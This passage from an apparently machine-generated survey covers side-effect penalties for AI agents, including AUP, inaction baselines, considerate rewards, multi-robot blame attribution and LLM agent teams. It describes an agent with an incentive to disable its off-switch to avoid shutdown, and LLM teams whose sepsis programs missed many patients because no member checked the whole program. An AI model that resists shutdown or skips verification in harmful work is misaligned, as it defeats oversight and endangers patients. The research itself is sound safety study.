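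| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be had the agent skipped only its last action | The penalty can miss delayed effects |

Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with using the starting state as a baseline through the example of a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can never be restored, so an agent that uses this baseline takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat. They call this behavior interference.

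The plain future-tasks bonus has the same flaw. Suppose one state will turn into another unless the agent prevents it. Preventing the change keeps both states reachable, since the agent can allow it later. Krakovna and colleagues calculate that the agent gains by preventing the change whenever F(old) > (1 − γ)F(new). With γ = 0.99, this is true if tasks that need the old state are more than 1% as likely as tasks that need the new one.

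Their solution adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the reference agent could also do it, so Nᵢ in the formula becomes the larger of the two agents' step counts. In the reference agent's world the customer has eaten the sushi, so the real agent gets no credit for saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere. They leave environments with chance events, which include most places with people, to later work.

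In small grid tests, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects wherever the computer had enough memory to run it. Without the reference agent, it took the sushi every time. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered about once in 20 episodes. In the hardest test, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

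The inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase can count as a deviation at every later step. The agent may then collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. This baseline can also penalize the agent for other people's responses. If neighbours rearrange their furniture around a new robot, the new arrangement still counts as a difference from a world without the robot.

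Stepwise inaction compares each action with inaction only once, which removes the reason to put the vase back. Turner and colleagues also intended it to account for other people's responses. But looking only one step ahead is not enough to capture some effects. They describe an agent that will be switched off permanently unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The formula compares disabling the switch at the first step with waiting one step and disabling it then. With γ = 0.996, the penalty before scaling is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with staying off. The version of AUP that learned without a model of the environment failed this test. The usual remedy is to simulate several steps of doing nothing after both the action and inaction.

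Even then, the penalty may not lead an agent to prevent damage it has set in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the start, although the 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise baseline.

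An agent can cancel its own effects by closing the door or by putting the vase back on the belt. People want the door closed, but putting the vase back defeats the purpose of the task, and a comparison with inaction does not by itself distinguish the two. It is also sometimes unclear what inaction should mean, since a driverless car that simply stopped steering at full speed would be dangerous.

### AUP in a larger world

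*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Green cells don't affect this reward, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

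The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a program learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Nobody designed this reward to relate to green cells. The agent then trained for a million steps to learn how much of the reward it could attain from different situations, and for 3.9 million steps to learn the task with the AUP penalty. One of the four tasks had an extra million steps, and another used an easier task early in training. The table compares the results with those of PPO, the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

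| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, with few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Create cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

A cruder method, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of these tasks. But the agent always earned less reward with it than with AUP, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. AUP gives the agent more freedom because it barely penalises what the agent can easily reverse. If the agent can move between two states in one step either way, their values under any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1 with SafeLife's γ of 0.97. A permanent loss can lower the value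 by about 33.

These are good results for a penalty with no information about what to protect, but they are not very stable. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. In another set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, the reverse of the pattern in the small grids, and the researchers could not explain why. When they made the penalty large enough, the agent stopped moving.

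The designer therefore still has to choose the size of the penalty. Turner and colleagues' earlier paper suggests starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that a program adjusts during use, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur.

### Other people's abilities

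All of these measures are modal, but they cover only what remains possible for the acting agent. In the corridor example, suppose either robot can drive out whenever it needs to. Robot B loses almost none of its own future abilities by joining robot A in the corridor, so its penalty is close to zero even though people are stuck. One of the small AUP tests included a person whom the agent should not bump into, but contact removed the person from the grid, so the measure could protect the person the same way it protected a crate.

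Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put other people's prospects into the agent's reward. Their method works as follows.

1. The agent does its task and stops in some final state s′. Other agents then use the same environment, each following a fixed policy.
2. The designer supplies a set of value functions and a probability P(V) for each. A value function V gives the return that someone can expect from each state. The set may represent several people, or several guesses about one person.
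3. At every step, the agent receives α₁ times its own reward. At the last step, it also receives γ × α₂ × F(s′), where F summarises how well the final state suits the others.

The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. With α₂ = 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward. There are three versions of F:

- the expected value, ΣP(V) × V(s′)
- the worst case, which is the lowest V(s′) of any value function with a positive probability
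- losses only, ΣP(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

In one test, an agent plays with a doll that five others will want afterwards. The expected-value version puts the doll near the majority. The worst-case version puts it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. The losses-only version leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for one of the others.

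The main comparison uses a simulated shared kitchen, where one cook works after another. Each entry below gives the first cook's extra steps, then the next cook's. The middle method, a simplified form of the future tasks method, values the next cook's task as if the first cook would do it.

| Scenario | Own reward only | Own future abilities | Next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
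| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, a cook who leaves the fridge open ruins the food for everyone, so cooks trained with either method learn to close it. The two methods lead to different behavior in the peanut scenario. Cleaning the kitchen takes one step and would be enough for the first cook, but the next cook has an allergy and needs it disinfected, which takes two steps. In the salt scenario, the first cook is tall and may leave the shaker on a high shelf that the next cook takes longer to reach. The method also rewards help in the cookie scenario, where the first cook turns on an oven that only the next cook needs.

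Other tests varied the weights. In a workshop with a single key, an agent with α₂ = 0 leaves without returning the key, so the next agent cannot make anything. With a small positive weight, the first agent returns the key with little or no loss of reward. At higher weights, it also carries materials for the second agent, and the average reward of the two falls. This is expected because an agent that values another's reward above its own will give up more than the other gains.

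When an agent gives different people separate weights, protecting one can burden another. In one test, agent 2 loses 20 whenever someone walks through its garden. If agent 1 gives agent 2's losses a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, agent 1 loses 50 to build a fence that keeps everyone out, and agent 3 has to take the longer path too.

Another version needs no values, only a list of what others may want to do and the states they can start from. The agent earns α₂ times the probability that the next person's activity is still possible. In the example, the agent must leave a mail-room key in one of three places, which 40%, 80% or 100% of possible users can enter. With α₂ = 1, it chooses the nearest place, which serves 40%. With α₂ = 5, it walks further to serve 80%, and it walks far enough to serve everyone only with α₂ = 25. Walking to the furthest place serves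 only another fifth of the possible users, so the extra walk is worthwhile only when the weight is large.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method, which assumes that the others wait until the agent has finished. This rarely happens in a shared building. Their 2021 preprint includes a variant for agents that act at the same time, in which the agent receives a share of the others' expected rewards at every step. The others must still follow fixed policies, an assumption that fails when, for example, two warehouse robots are both learning.

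The added term can also discourage an agent from finishing. If everyone loses 1 per step, the others' values are negative, and the agent can avoid that loss by never reaching a final state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the expected-value version rules this out when there is no discounting, the agent's own reward is always negative, and some policy is certain to finish. AUP has a related weakness. In the small grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary return to zero, and with λ above 1 the agent never went to the goal.

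Information about other people is probably the hardest part to obtain. In the experiments, the agent knew the others' value functions or had to consider only a few possibilities. If its distribution over these possibilities is wrong, the agent might fail to accommodate people or even harm them. Different people's rewards may also have different scales. If one person's returns run to 100 and another's to 1, the expected-value version will mostly serve the first. The designer can adjust the weights to compensate, but there is no agreed way to choose them.

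### How much consideration is enough?

If all the agents in a group care about one another, it's possible to estimate how much caring the group needs. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of n agents keep a share s of its own reward Rᵢ and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

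The self-interest level is the largest share s of their own payoff that agents can keep, splitting the rest equally among the others, while every agent does better by cooperating. Suppose four people can each put $1 into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. Each dollar returns 50 cents to every person. Under this sharing rule, a person gains 0.5 − s by contributing, so the self-interest level is 0.5. With n agents, the level cannot be below 1/n, because at that share everyone maximises the group's total.

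Larger games have no such formula, so Willis and colleagues first trained agents to be selfish and then lowered s in stages until the group did about as well as it ever would. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back only if the agents leave some on the trees. The self-interest level was between 0.29 and 0.33, so an agent could count its own apples about two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if the seven agents keep a river clean, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29. The estimates come from five training runs at each setting.

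A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so agents benefit in the long run from eating the kind whose reward they share, even though selfish mushrooms were apparently meant to be the tempting choice.

The method helps only those who take part in the exchange. In the corridor, the robots' combined reward is highest when both go in, so sharing it between them changes nothing. Counting the people as a third party with a loss of 6 could change this, but someone would first have to notice that loss. The second robot would then gain s by entering and lose 6 × (1 − s)/2, so it would stay out if it kept less than three-quarters of its own reward.

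### Assistants and bystanders

A personal assistant has reason to consider only the person it assists. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects bystanders. It measures a person's control by their empowerment, the amount of information their actions carry about what happens next. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, the person has two bits of empowerment. If an assistant's behaviour makes all four lead to the same square, the person has none. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

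The experiments used 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with boxes that could block the way. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
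| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective mattered more for bystanders than its capability, and more capable assistants were not always worse for them. In the last row, assistants that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements were noise that interfered with this goal. The empowerment calculation already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so freezing it brought less benefit.

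In other layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or left a bystander trapped behind a box because freeing it would not help the user. Leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment here because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes let the bystander out. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, it has no effect.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them can take. The experiments used a tiny grid and simulated people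 who never adapted to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence about real assistants.

### Low impact as a stand-in

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build on Amodei and colleagues' remark that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others. If so, it seems odd to measure the agent's own abilities. That measure can overstate or understate harm to others. AUP penalises harmless and even helpful changes if they alter what the agent could achieve. In the peanut scenario, an agent that protected only its own abilities left the kitchen unusable for someone with an allergy.

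The reason to use the proxy is that the designer may not know which effects are harmful. Turner and colleagues point out that people can often say what an agent should do but cannot list everything it should not do. A considerate reward does not remove this difficulty, because it requires a distribution over what other people value. A designer with an accurate distribution would already know a lot about which effects are harmful.

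The disagreement therefore depends on how closely changes in the agent's abilities match changes in other people's. A broken vase is gone for everyone, so a penalty based on the robot's options also protects the owner. But an action can affect the agent and other people differently when their needs or bodies differ from the agent's, as in the kitchen, or when the agent gains from what others lose. SafeLife does not test this, because its side-effect score measures damage to patterns rather than what anyone else can do.

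Protecting other people's options is a compromise that does not require knowing their goals, but it can also miss some side effects. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment measures the amount of control, but not what is controlled. If an agent breaks a vase but makes something else available in its place, empowerment may stay the same. The mail-room version avoids this by naming the activities to protect. In the warehouse, the manager would have to think of "people can walk through the corridor", but would not have to foresee that two large shelves might block it.

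## Side effects that arise only from joint action

Either robot alone leaves people in the corridor room to pass, so a penalty on what one robot changes cannot prevent the two from blocking it together. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies this kind of harm as a risk that single-agent safety tests cannot predict. Two methods address it directly. RECON divides the joint penalty among the robots so that each can plan alone, while coordinated lexicographic Q-learning has the robots choose their actions together.

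Both methods rest on much the same assumptions:

- The tasks are independent, so without the joint penalty each robot could plan alone.
- A robot working alone causes no harm, or a negligible amount.
- The robots' models contain nothing about the harm. They learn of it only through a penalty on their joint behaviour.
- The harm is undesirable, but it is not catastrophic and does not stop the robots from finishing their tasks.

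The robots' plans now depend on each other, because the penalty for robot A's route depends on where robot B is. Both methods give the task priority over the joint penalty, but the designer can allow some slack on the task.

### Dividing the penalty

In RECON, the algorithm of Rustagi and Saisubramanian, a central program observes the whole team while the robots plan separately.

1. Each robot finds the best policy for its own task and ignores the others. This is its naive policy.
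2. A monitor calculates the penalty for the robots' joint policy. If the penalty is within a set tolerance, the process stops here.
3. A blame resolver divides the penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, with its task as the first objective and its own share of the penalty as the second.

In the third step, the resolver calculates how much lower the penalty could have been if one robot had been different and the others had stayed the same. It varies only shared features that the robots can change and that affect the penalty, such as the size of the shelf a robot carries, and it considers only situations the robots could reach. For example, it compares a robot carrying a large shelf with the same robot carrying a small one in the same place.

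Let R(s) be the joint penalty in the current state s, and let R* be the highest joint penalty possible. Let mᵢ be the lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about by changing its own features. The resolver first calculates

bᵢ = ½ × (R* + ε + R(s) − mᵢ)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Robot i's blame is then its share of the total:

Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

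The shares always add up to the joint penalty. A robot that could have reduced the penalty a lot gets a larger share than one that could have reduced it only a little.

These blame values cover only the situations that arise under the naive policies. Once robots switch routes, they may meet in places that have no blame values. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model to predict a robot's penalty from a few features, which avoids rerunning the whole procedure after every policy change. In the warehouse, these features are the shelf's size, its stage of delivery and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor. The best version of the model also learns from the hypothetical situations that the resolver compared.

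### Who pays for two large shelves?

Suppose three robots are in the corridor. The joint penalty is 0 for one large shelf, 6 for two and 10 for three. Robots 1 and 2 carry large shelves and robot 3 carries a small one, so the joint penalty is 6 and R* is 10.

If robot 1 had carried a small shelf, the penalty would have been 0. Ignoring ε, b₁ is therefore ½ × (10 + 6 − 0) = 8, and b₂ is the same. The only other option for robot 3 is a large shelf, which would have raised the penalty to 10, so b₃ is ½ × (10 + 6 − 10) = 3. The three values add up to 19, so robots 1 and 2 each get 6 × 8/19, or about 2.53, and robot 3 gets 6 × 3/19, or about 0.95.

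Robot 3 has done nothing wrong, but the rescaling gives it a penalty. Its raw difference is 6 − 10 = −4. A negative share would make no sense as a penalty, so the formula adds R* to every robot's difference before dividing, which makes robot 3's value positive. Any bystander is penalized in the same way, because bᵢ is positive whenever the joint penalty is.

The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss, avoids this. It adds the robots to the corridor one at a time, assigns each robot the increase in the penalty when it enters, and averages these increases over every possible order. Robot 1 enters after robot 2 in half of the orders and is assigned 6 in each, so its average is 3. Robot 2 also gets 3, and robot 3 gets 0 because it never increases the penalty.

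Difference rewards are a simpler method that compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had been absent or had followed a default policy. Without robot 1, the penalty falls from 6 to 0, so robot 1 is responsible for 6. The same is true of robot 2, so the two robots are assigned a total penalty of 12 for a harm of 6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the difference-reward formula for teams of language-model agents under the name counterfactual credit assignment.

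RECON's added constant can be useful. Suppose instead that two large shelves are enough to block the corridor, which carries a penalty of 6, and that further shelves make no difference. Three robots with large shelves and one with a small shelf are in the corridor.

| Method | Two large, one small | Three large, one small, flat cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards | 6, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
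| RECON | 2.53, 2.53, 0.95 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 |

In the flat case, no single robot can unblock the corridor, so difference rewards penalize none of them. RECON still distributes the whole penalty, but it gives the harmless robot the same share as each of the others. Only the Shapley value gives the harmless robot a different share.

Even a small penalty on a bystander can matter, because a robot that puts its task first will use any slack it has to avoid the penalty. Robot 3 may therefore take a detour that helps nobody. If there are enough harmless robots, they can together receive most of the penalty. With the costs from the first example, 98 robots with small shelves alongside the two with large ones would receive about 95% of it.

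The main argument for RECON is that it requires less computation. An exact Shapley value needs the penalty for every subgroup, and 100 robots have about 10³⁰ subgroups, whereas RECON needs only each robot's own alternatives. The difference is smaller if harm arises in small groups, because the Shapley value of a sum of penalties is the sum of the separate Shapley values. A designer who knows that at most six robots fit in each corridor can therefore calculate the Shapley value one corridor at a time, with at most 64 subgroups in each.

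### How well RECON worked

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON on five maps in each of three simulated settings. The first is the warehouse. In the second, underwater robots collect chemical samples and may damage coral when several pass close to it. In the third, robots cook soup in a kitchen and should keep ingredients away from smelly bins.

RECON and its generalised versions had lower penalties than difference rewards and a considerate reward in all three settings, across different team sizes. In these comparisons, only the half of the robots with the most blame replanned. Some harm could remain even when every robot replanned, because the robots still had to complete their tasks optimally.

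The time in minutes to solve problems with 100 robots was as follows.

| Method | Underwater | Kitchen | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate reward | 1.1 | 121.3 | 9.1 |
| Difference rewards | 2.9 | 174.4 | 10.0 |
| RECON | 4.0 | 205.1 | 12.4 |
| Generalised RECON with hypothetical situations | 5.7 | 288 | 19.0 |

Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The kitchen took nearly five hours, which is slow, but planning over all the joint states of 100 robots would be infeasible.

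Two real wheeled robots then made deliveries in a room whose layout made some harm unavoidable. Under their naive policies, 40.3% of the states they encountered were harmful. Difference rewards reduced this only to 38.9%, the considerate reward raised it to 46.8%, and Generalised RECON reduced it to 10.3%.

That is a large improvement, but the test does not isolate joint harm. The robots received a penalty when *one or both* were in a marked spot, so a robot could cause harm alone. The simulations have a milder form of the same problem. Their penalty grows with the logarithm of αN + 1, where N is the number of robots involved and α sets the penalty's sensitivity to N. With α = 1, one robot already incurs 63% of the penalty for two, and for any α it incurs at least half. This fits badly with the assumption that robots are harmless alone. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)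 attributes the scarcity of evidence on interaction failures largely to a lack of controlled tests that can isolate them.

The comparison with considerate rewards is also weaker than it looks, because Rustagi and Saisubramanian replaced the other agents' expected returns with the part of the joint penalty that RECON had assigned to the other robots. They attribute the poor result on two robots to the smaller joint penalty, which made each robot less cautious. The result is little evidence about how considerate rewards would work for a robot that has information about what the people around it need.

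### Choosing actions together

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) keeps the penalty joint and lets the robots communicate. In addition to the shared assumptions, it assumes that the groups that cause harm together are much smaller than the whole team, and that the harm follows immediately from the group's actions.

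The designer supplies an interaction graph, which links robots that can jointly cause harm. The joint penalty is the sum of one term per group of linked robots, and each group needs only a table of its own members' states and actions. One member of each group, the delegate, stores the table and updates it from experience.

At each step, every robot removes the actions that would reduce its performance on its own task by more than the slack allows. The robots then use a message-passing algorithm called Max-Sum to search for the combination of remaining actions with the least expected harm. Each message lists the best result achievable on the sender's side of the graph for each action the receiver might take.

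Suppose robot B can use a north corridor, which it shares with A, or a south corridor, which it shares with C. Blocking a corridor carries a penalty of 6. A has to go north because its detour exceeds its slack, but C can detour. A therefore sends B the values −6 for north and 0 for south, while C sends 0 for both. B adds the values and chooses south, and C takes the detour. None of them needs to know the others' tasks. On a graph without loops, such as those in the experiments, this method finds the best combination exactly.

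Designers can have the system learn the penalty from human feedback instead of writing it by hand. A simulator shows joint actions to a person, who approves or disapproves of each one, and a classifier predicts the person's answers for the rest. Choudhury and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which joint actions to show. Random queries draw combinations of states and actions at random. Trajectory queries show what the robots do when they mostly follow their original policies.

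Choudhury and colleagues ran this comparison with five robots in each of two simulations. In one, robots pushed boxes in adjoining areas, and some floors made a loud noise when neighbours pushed at the same time. Random queries gave better results with more questions, and nearly matched the results of learning from a perfect model of the person's judgements. Results from trajectory queries fluctuated because the person never saw the unfamiliar combinations that robots try once they start to change their behaviour. In the other simulation, robots painted walls and could crowd a narrow corridor. Random queries did better at first, but with more questions both approaches halved the side effects. The researchers assumed error-free feedback, which is optimistic for people who have to judge the actions of five robots at once.

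With six robots pushing boxes, the coordinated method removed about 60% of the side effects while each robot kept at least 90% of its original task value. With seven, it removed 90% but required much more slack. The seven robots also worked on larger grids, so the improvement doesn't show that the method gets better with more robots. The table compares the coordinated method with two versions without communication. One split each group's penalty equally among its members, and the other received a ready-made penalty for each robot.

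| Robots | Slack used: coordinated | Equal split | Individual penalties supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 35.9% | 45.7% | 26.4% |

The coordinated method removed more side effects than either alternative at every size. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that it did so "without using much slack". That is fair for four to six robots but hard to reconcile with the 35.9% figure. Equal splitting always used more slack than coordination and could burden robots very unevenly. With four robots, one used 21.6% and another 0.5%.

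To coordinate, the robots have to observe one another and exchange messages at every step, even after training. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that this kind of optimisation becomes intractable for large problems. Their own tests used up to 100 robots, compared with seven here.

### Blame as a moral judgement

RECON uses "blame" to mean a number that guides training. Philosophers and computer scientists have also tried to define what it means for an agent to deserve blame, and their definitions include some things that RECON leaves out.

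*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he concludes that his own choice makes no difference and overfishes too. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bases blame on how much an agent believed it could change the outcome, and how much it would have had to give up to do so. That definition assigns each fisherman almost no blame, although the group is clearly at fault. This is the flat corridor case on a larger scale, and difference rewards fail in the same way.

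Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. For any way in which a group could have coordinated, its blame is

δ × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

where δ is how much that coordination would have reduced the probability of the harm, and N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much cost counts as an excuse. The group's blame is the highest value over all the ways it could have coordinated. If the fishermen speak different languages and could hardly have agreed on anything, the extra cost is close to N and their blame is close to zero. If they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, their blame is high.

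They then divide the group's blame among its members under three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's blame, they must not depend on the agents' names, and an agent that contributes more to the blame of every group must not get a smaller share. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

Blame in the corridor is divided differently when the reward each robot loses by detouring is counted. Suppose robot A loses 1 unit of reward by detouring and robot B loses 8. RECON gives each a penalty of 3, because either could have prevented the whole harm. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's definition, with N = 10 and lost reward as the only cost, A alone has a blame of 0.9 and B alone has 0.2. The pair has 0.9, because the harm is avoided with the least lost reward when A moves. The Shapley value then gives A 0.8 and B 0.1. A designer who wants only one robot to give way can use these values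 to choose A, which loses less reward by moving.

The definition can also give less obvious results. In one example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wants, though members could have put social pressure on one another. If one member believes that such pressure is less effective, the committee's blame, calculated from her beliefs, falls from about 0.39 to 0.32. Her own blame rises slightly, from 0.073 to 0.079, because her vote matters more when the group could have done less.

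How much blame each agent gets depends on whose beliefs count. Judged by their own beliefs, the warehouse robots deserve no blame, because their models contained no people. Friedenberg and Halpern also allow blame to be judged by the beliefs an agent ought to have had, and they mention a drunk driver who sincerely thought he was safe. RECON in effect uses the monitor's beliefs. Some philosophers also reject the condition that individual shares must add up to the group's blame. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which no single ingredient accounts for.

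Friedenberg and Halpern consider only one action per agent, but robots act repeatedly. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, cover repeated actions. They divide the gap between the team's actual return and the best possible return among the agents as blame. One property they want is performance monotonicity, which means that an agent's blame should not increase if it switches to a policy that raises the team's return while the other agents keep theirs.

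The Shapley value fails this test. Suppose robot A never helps to lift a heavy shelf. The team earns 5 if robot B waits beside the shelf for help, and 6 if B carries small shelves instead. Lifting the heavy shelf together would earn 20, but if A waited at the heavy shelf while B carried small ones, the team would still earn only 6. Because A never helps, B should carry small shelves. Yet B's Shapley blame is 7 if it carries small shelves and only 0.5 if it waits, because when B waits, A could raise the team's earnings to 20 just by helping. Training B to reduce its Shapley blame would therefore teach it to wait by the heavy shelf, even though the team earns less that way.

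Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame can satisfy performance monotonicity along with all three of these properties: distributing all the blame, treating equal agents equally, and giving no blame to agents who never make a difference. Blaming each agent only for what it could have improved by itself satisfies performance monotonicity. But in a test with four agents, this method assigned too much total blame when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and none when two had to act together.

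Their compromise, average participation, takes the improvement that each possible subgroup could have made, splits it equally among the members who can ever make a difference, and averages the results over all subgroups. In the example with two large shelves and one small one, it assigns the robots penalties of 2.57, 2.57 and 0. The harmless robot therefore receives no penalty, but 0.86 of the total is left unassigned. The method satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, though it leaves more blame unassigned as more agents have to act together.

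In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou et al. (2025) trace how the effect of one action in a sequence of decisions passes through other agents' responses, and use the Shapley value to divide that part of the effect among those agents. They tested the method in a grid world with agents assisted by language models and in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

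### When both robots give way

RECON gives each robot a penalty that depends only on its own state. In the two-robot corridor example, it divides the joint penalty of 6 equally, so each robot's model then contains a penalty of 3 for being in the corridor. Without slack, this changes nothing, because the detour lowers task reward by 1 and the task comes first. With enough slack, both robots take the detour, for a total of 18 instead of 19, which is the same problem that a uniform fee had.

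Letting only half of the robots replan happens to solve this problem. If the system breaks the tie and only robot A replans, A takes the detour, B stays in the corridor, and the total is 19. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose to update half because updating every robot is impractical in a large system. Half is the right fraction here only because there are two robots. If five robots with large shelves shared the corridor, four would have to leave to unblock it.

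Coordinated Q-learning never sends both robots into the corridor if its tables are correct and the slack permits a detour. The other three combinations of routes cause no harm, but the published rule minimizes harm without using task reward to break ties, so it can send both robots on the detour. Adding a small bonus for task reward at that stage would be enough to raise the task reward from 18 to 19.

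Another approach is to control which changes take effect together. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) studies teams of language-model agents planning routes for robots that might collide. The agents propose improvements to their own robots' routes and receive corrections about the effects on other robots. A separate step determines which improvements the team can adopt at the same time. In the corridor, either robot's detour alone would raise the total from 14 to 19, but both together would raise it only to 18. A team that adopts one detour and then checks again would reject the second because it would lower the total.

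That paper also deals with tasks that depend on each other, which RECON and coordinated Q-learning exclude. If two robots have to lift a shelf together, neither can plan its task alone, so RECON's first step fails. Rustagi and Saisubramanian leave such tasks to future work. Such tasks are also difficult for a central planner. In one set of runs in *Local Work, Global Progress*, a single language model that wrote all nine routes produced a safe plan in only one out of ten.

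### What the monitor has to know

RECON's monitor starts with a complete penalty function. It can calculate the penalty for two large shelves in a corridor, or for three when only two are there. So RECON addresses the problem that each robot's reward depends only on that robot, but not the problem that nobody knew of the harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian allow for a penalty learned from human feedback, but someone still has to recognise the relevant features first. A monitor that records only the robots' positions could not distinguish large shelves from small ones.

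Choudhury and colleagues' method requires less information about the penalty but more about which agents cause it. Its interaction graph must link every group of agents that can do harm together. For example, two robots in different rooms might trip a fuse with their combined load. If the designer leaves out the link between them, the pair has no table for storing the penalty, so learning would have to attribute it to groups that did not cause it, or ignore it.

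### Teams of language models

Teams of language-model agents provide evidence about what happens when nobody calculates blame. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one project-manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

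With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or on one kind of teamwork, would not have predicted how its teams behave.

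A single agent could have written the same harmful program, so these are not joint side effects in the strict sense. The team did worse because its members kept to their own parts. They were less likely to run the complete program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and fix the problem if they noticed it. On the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. On the recommender, they accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

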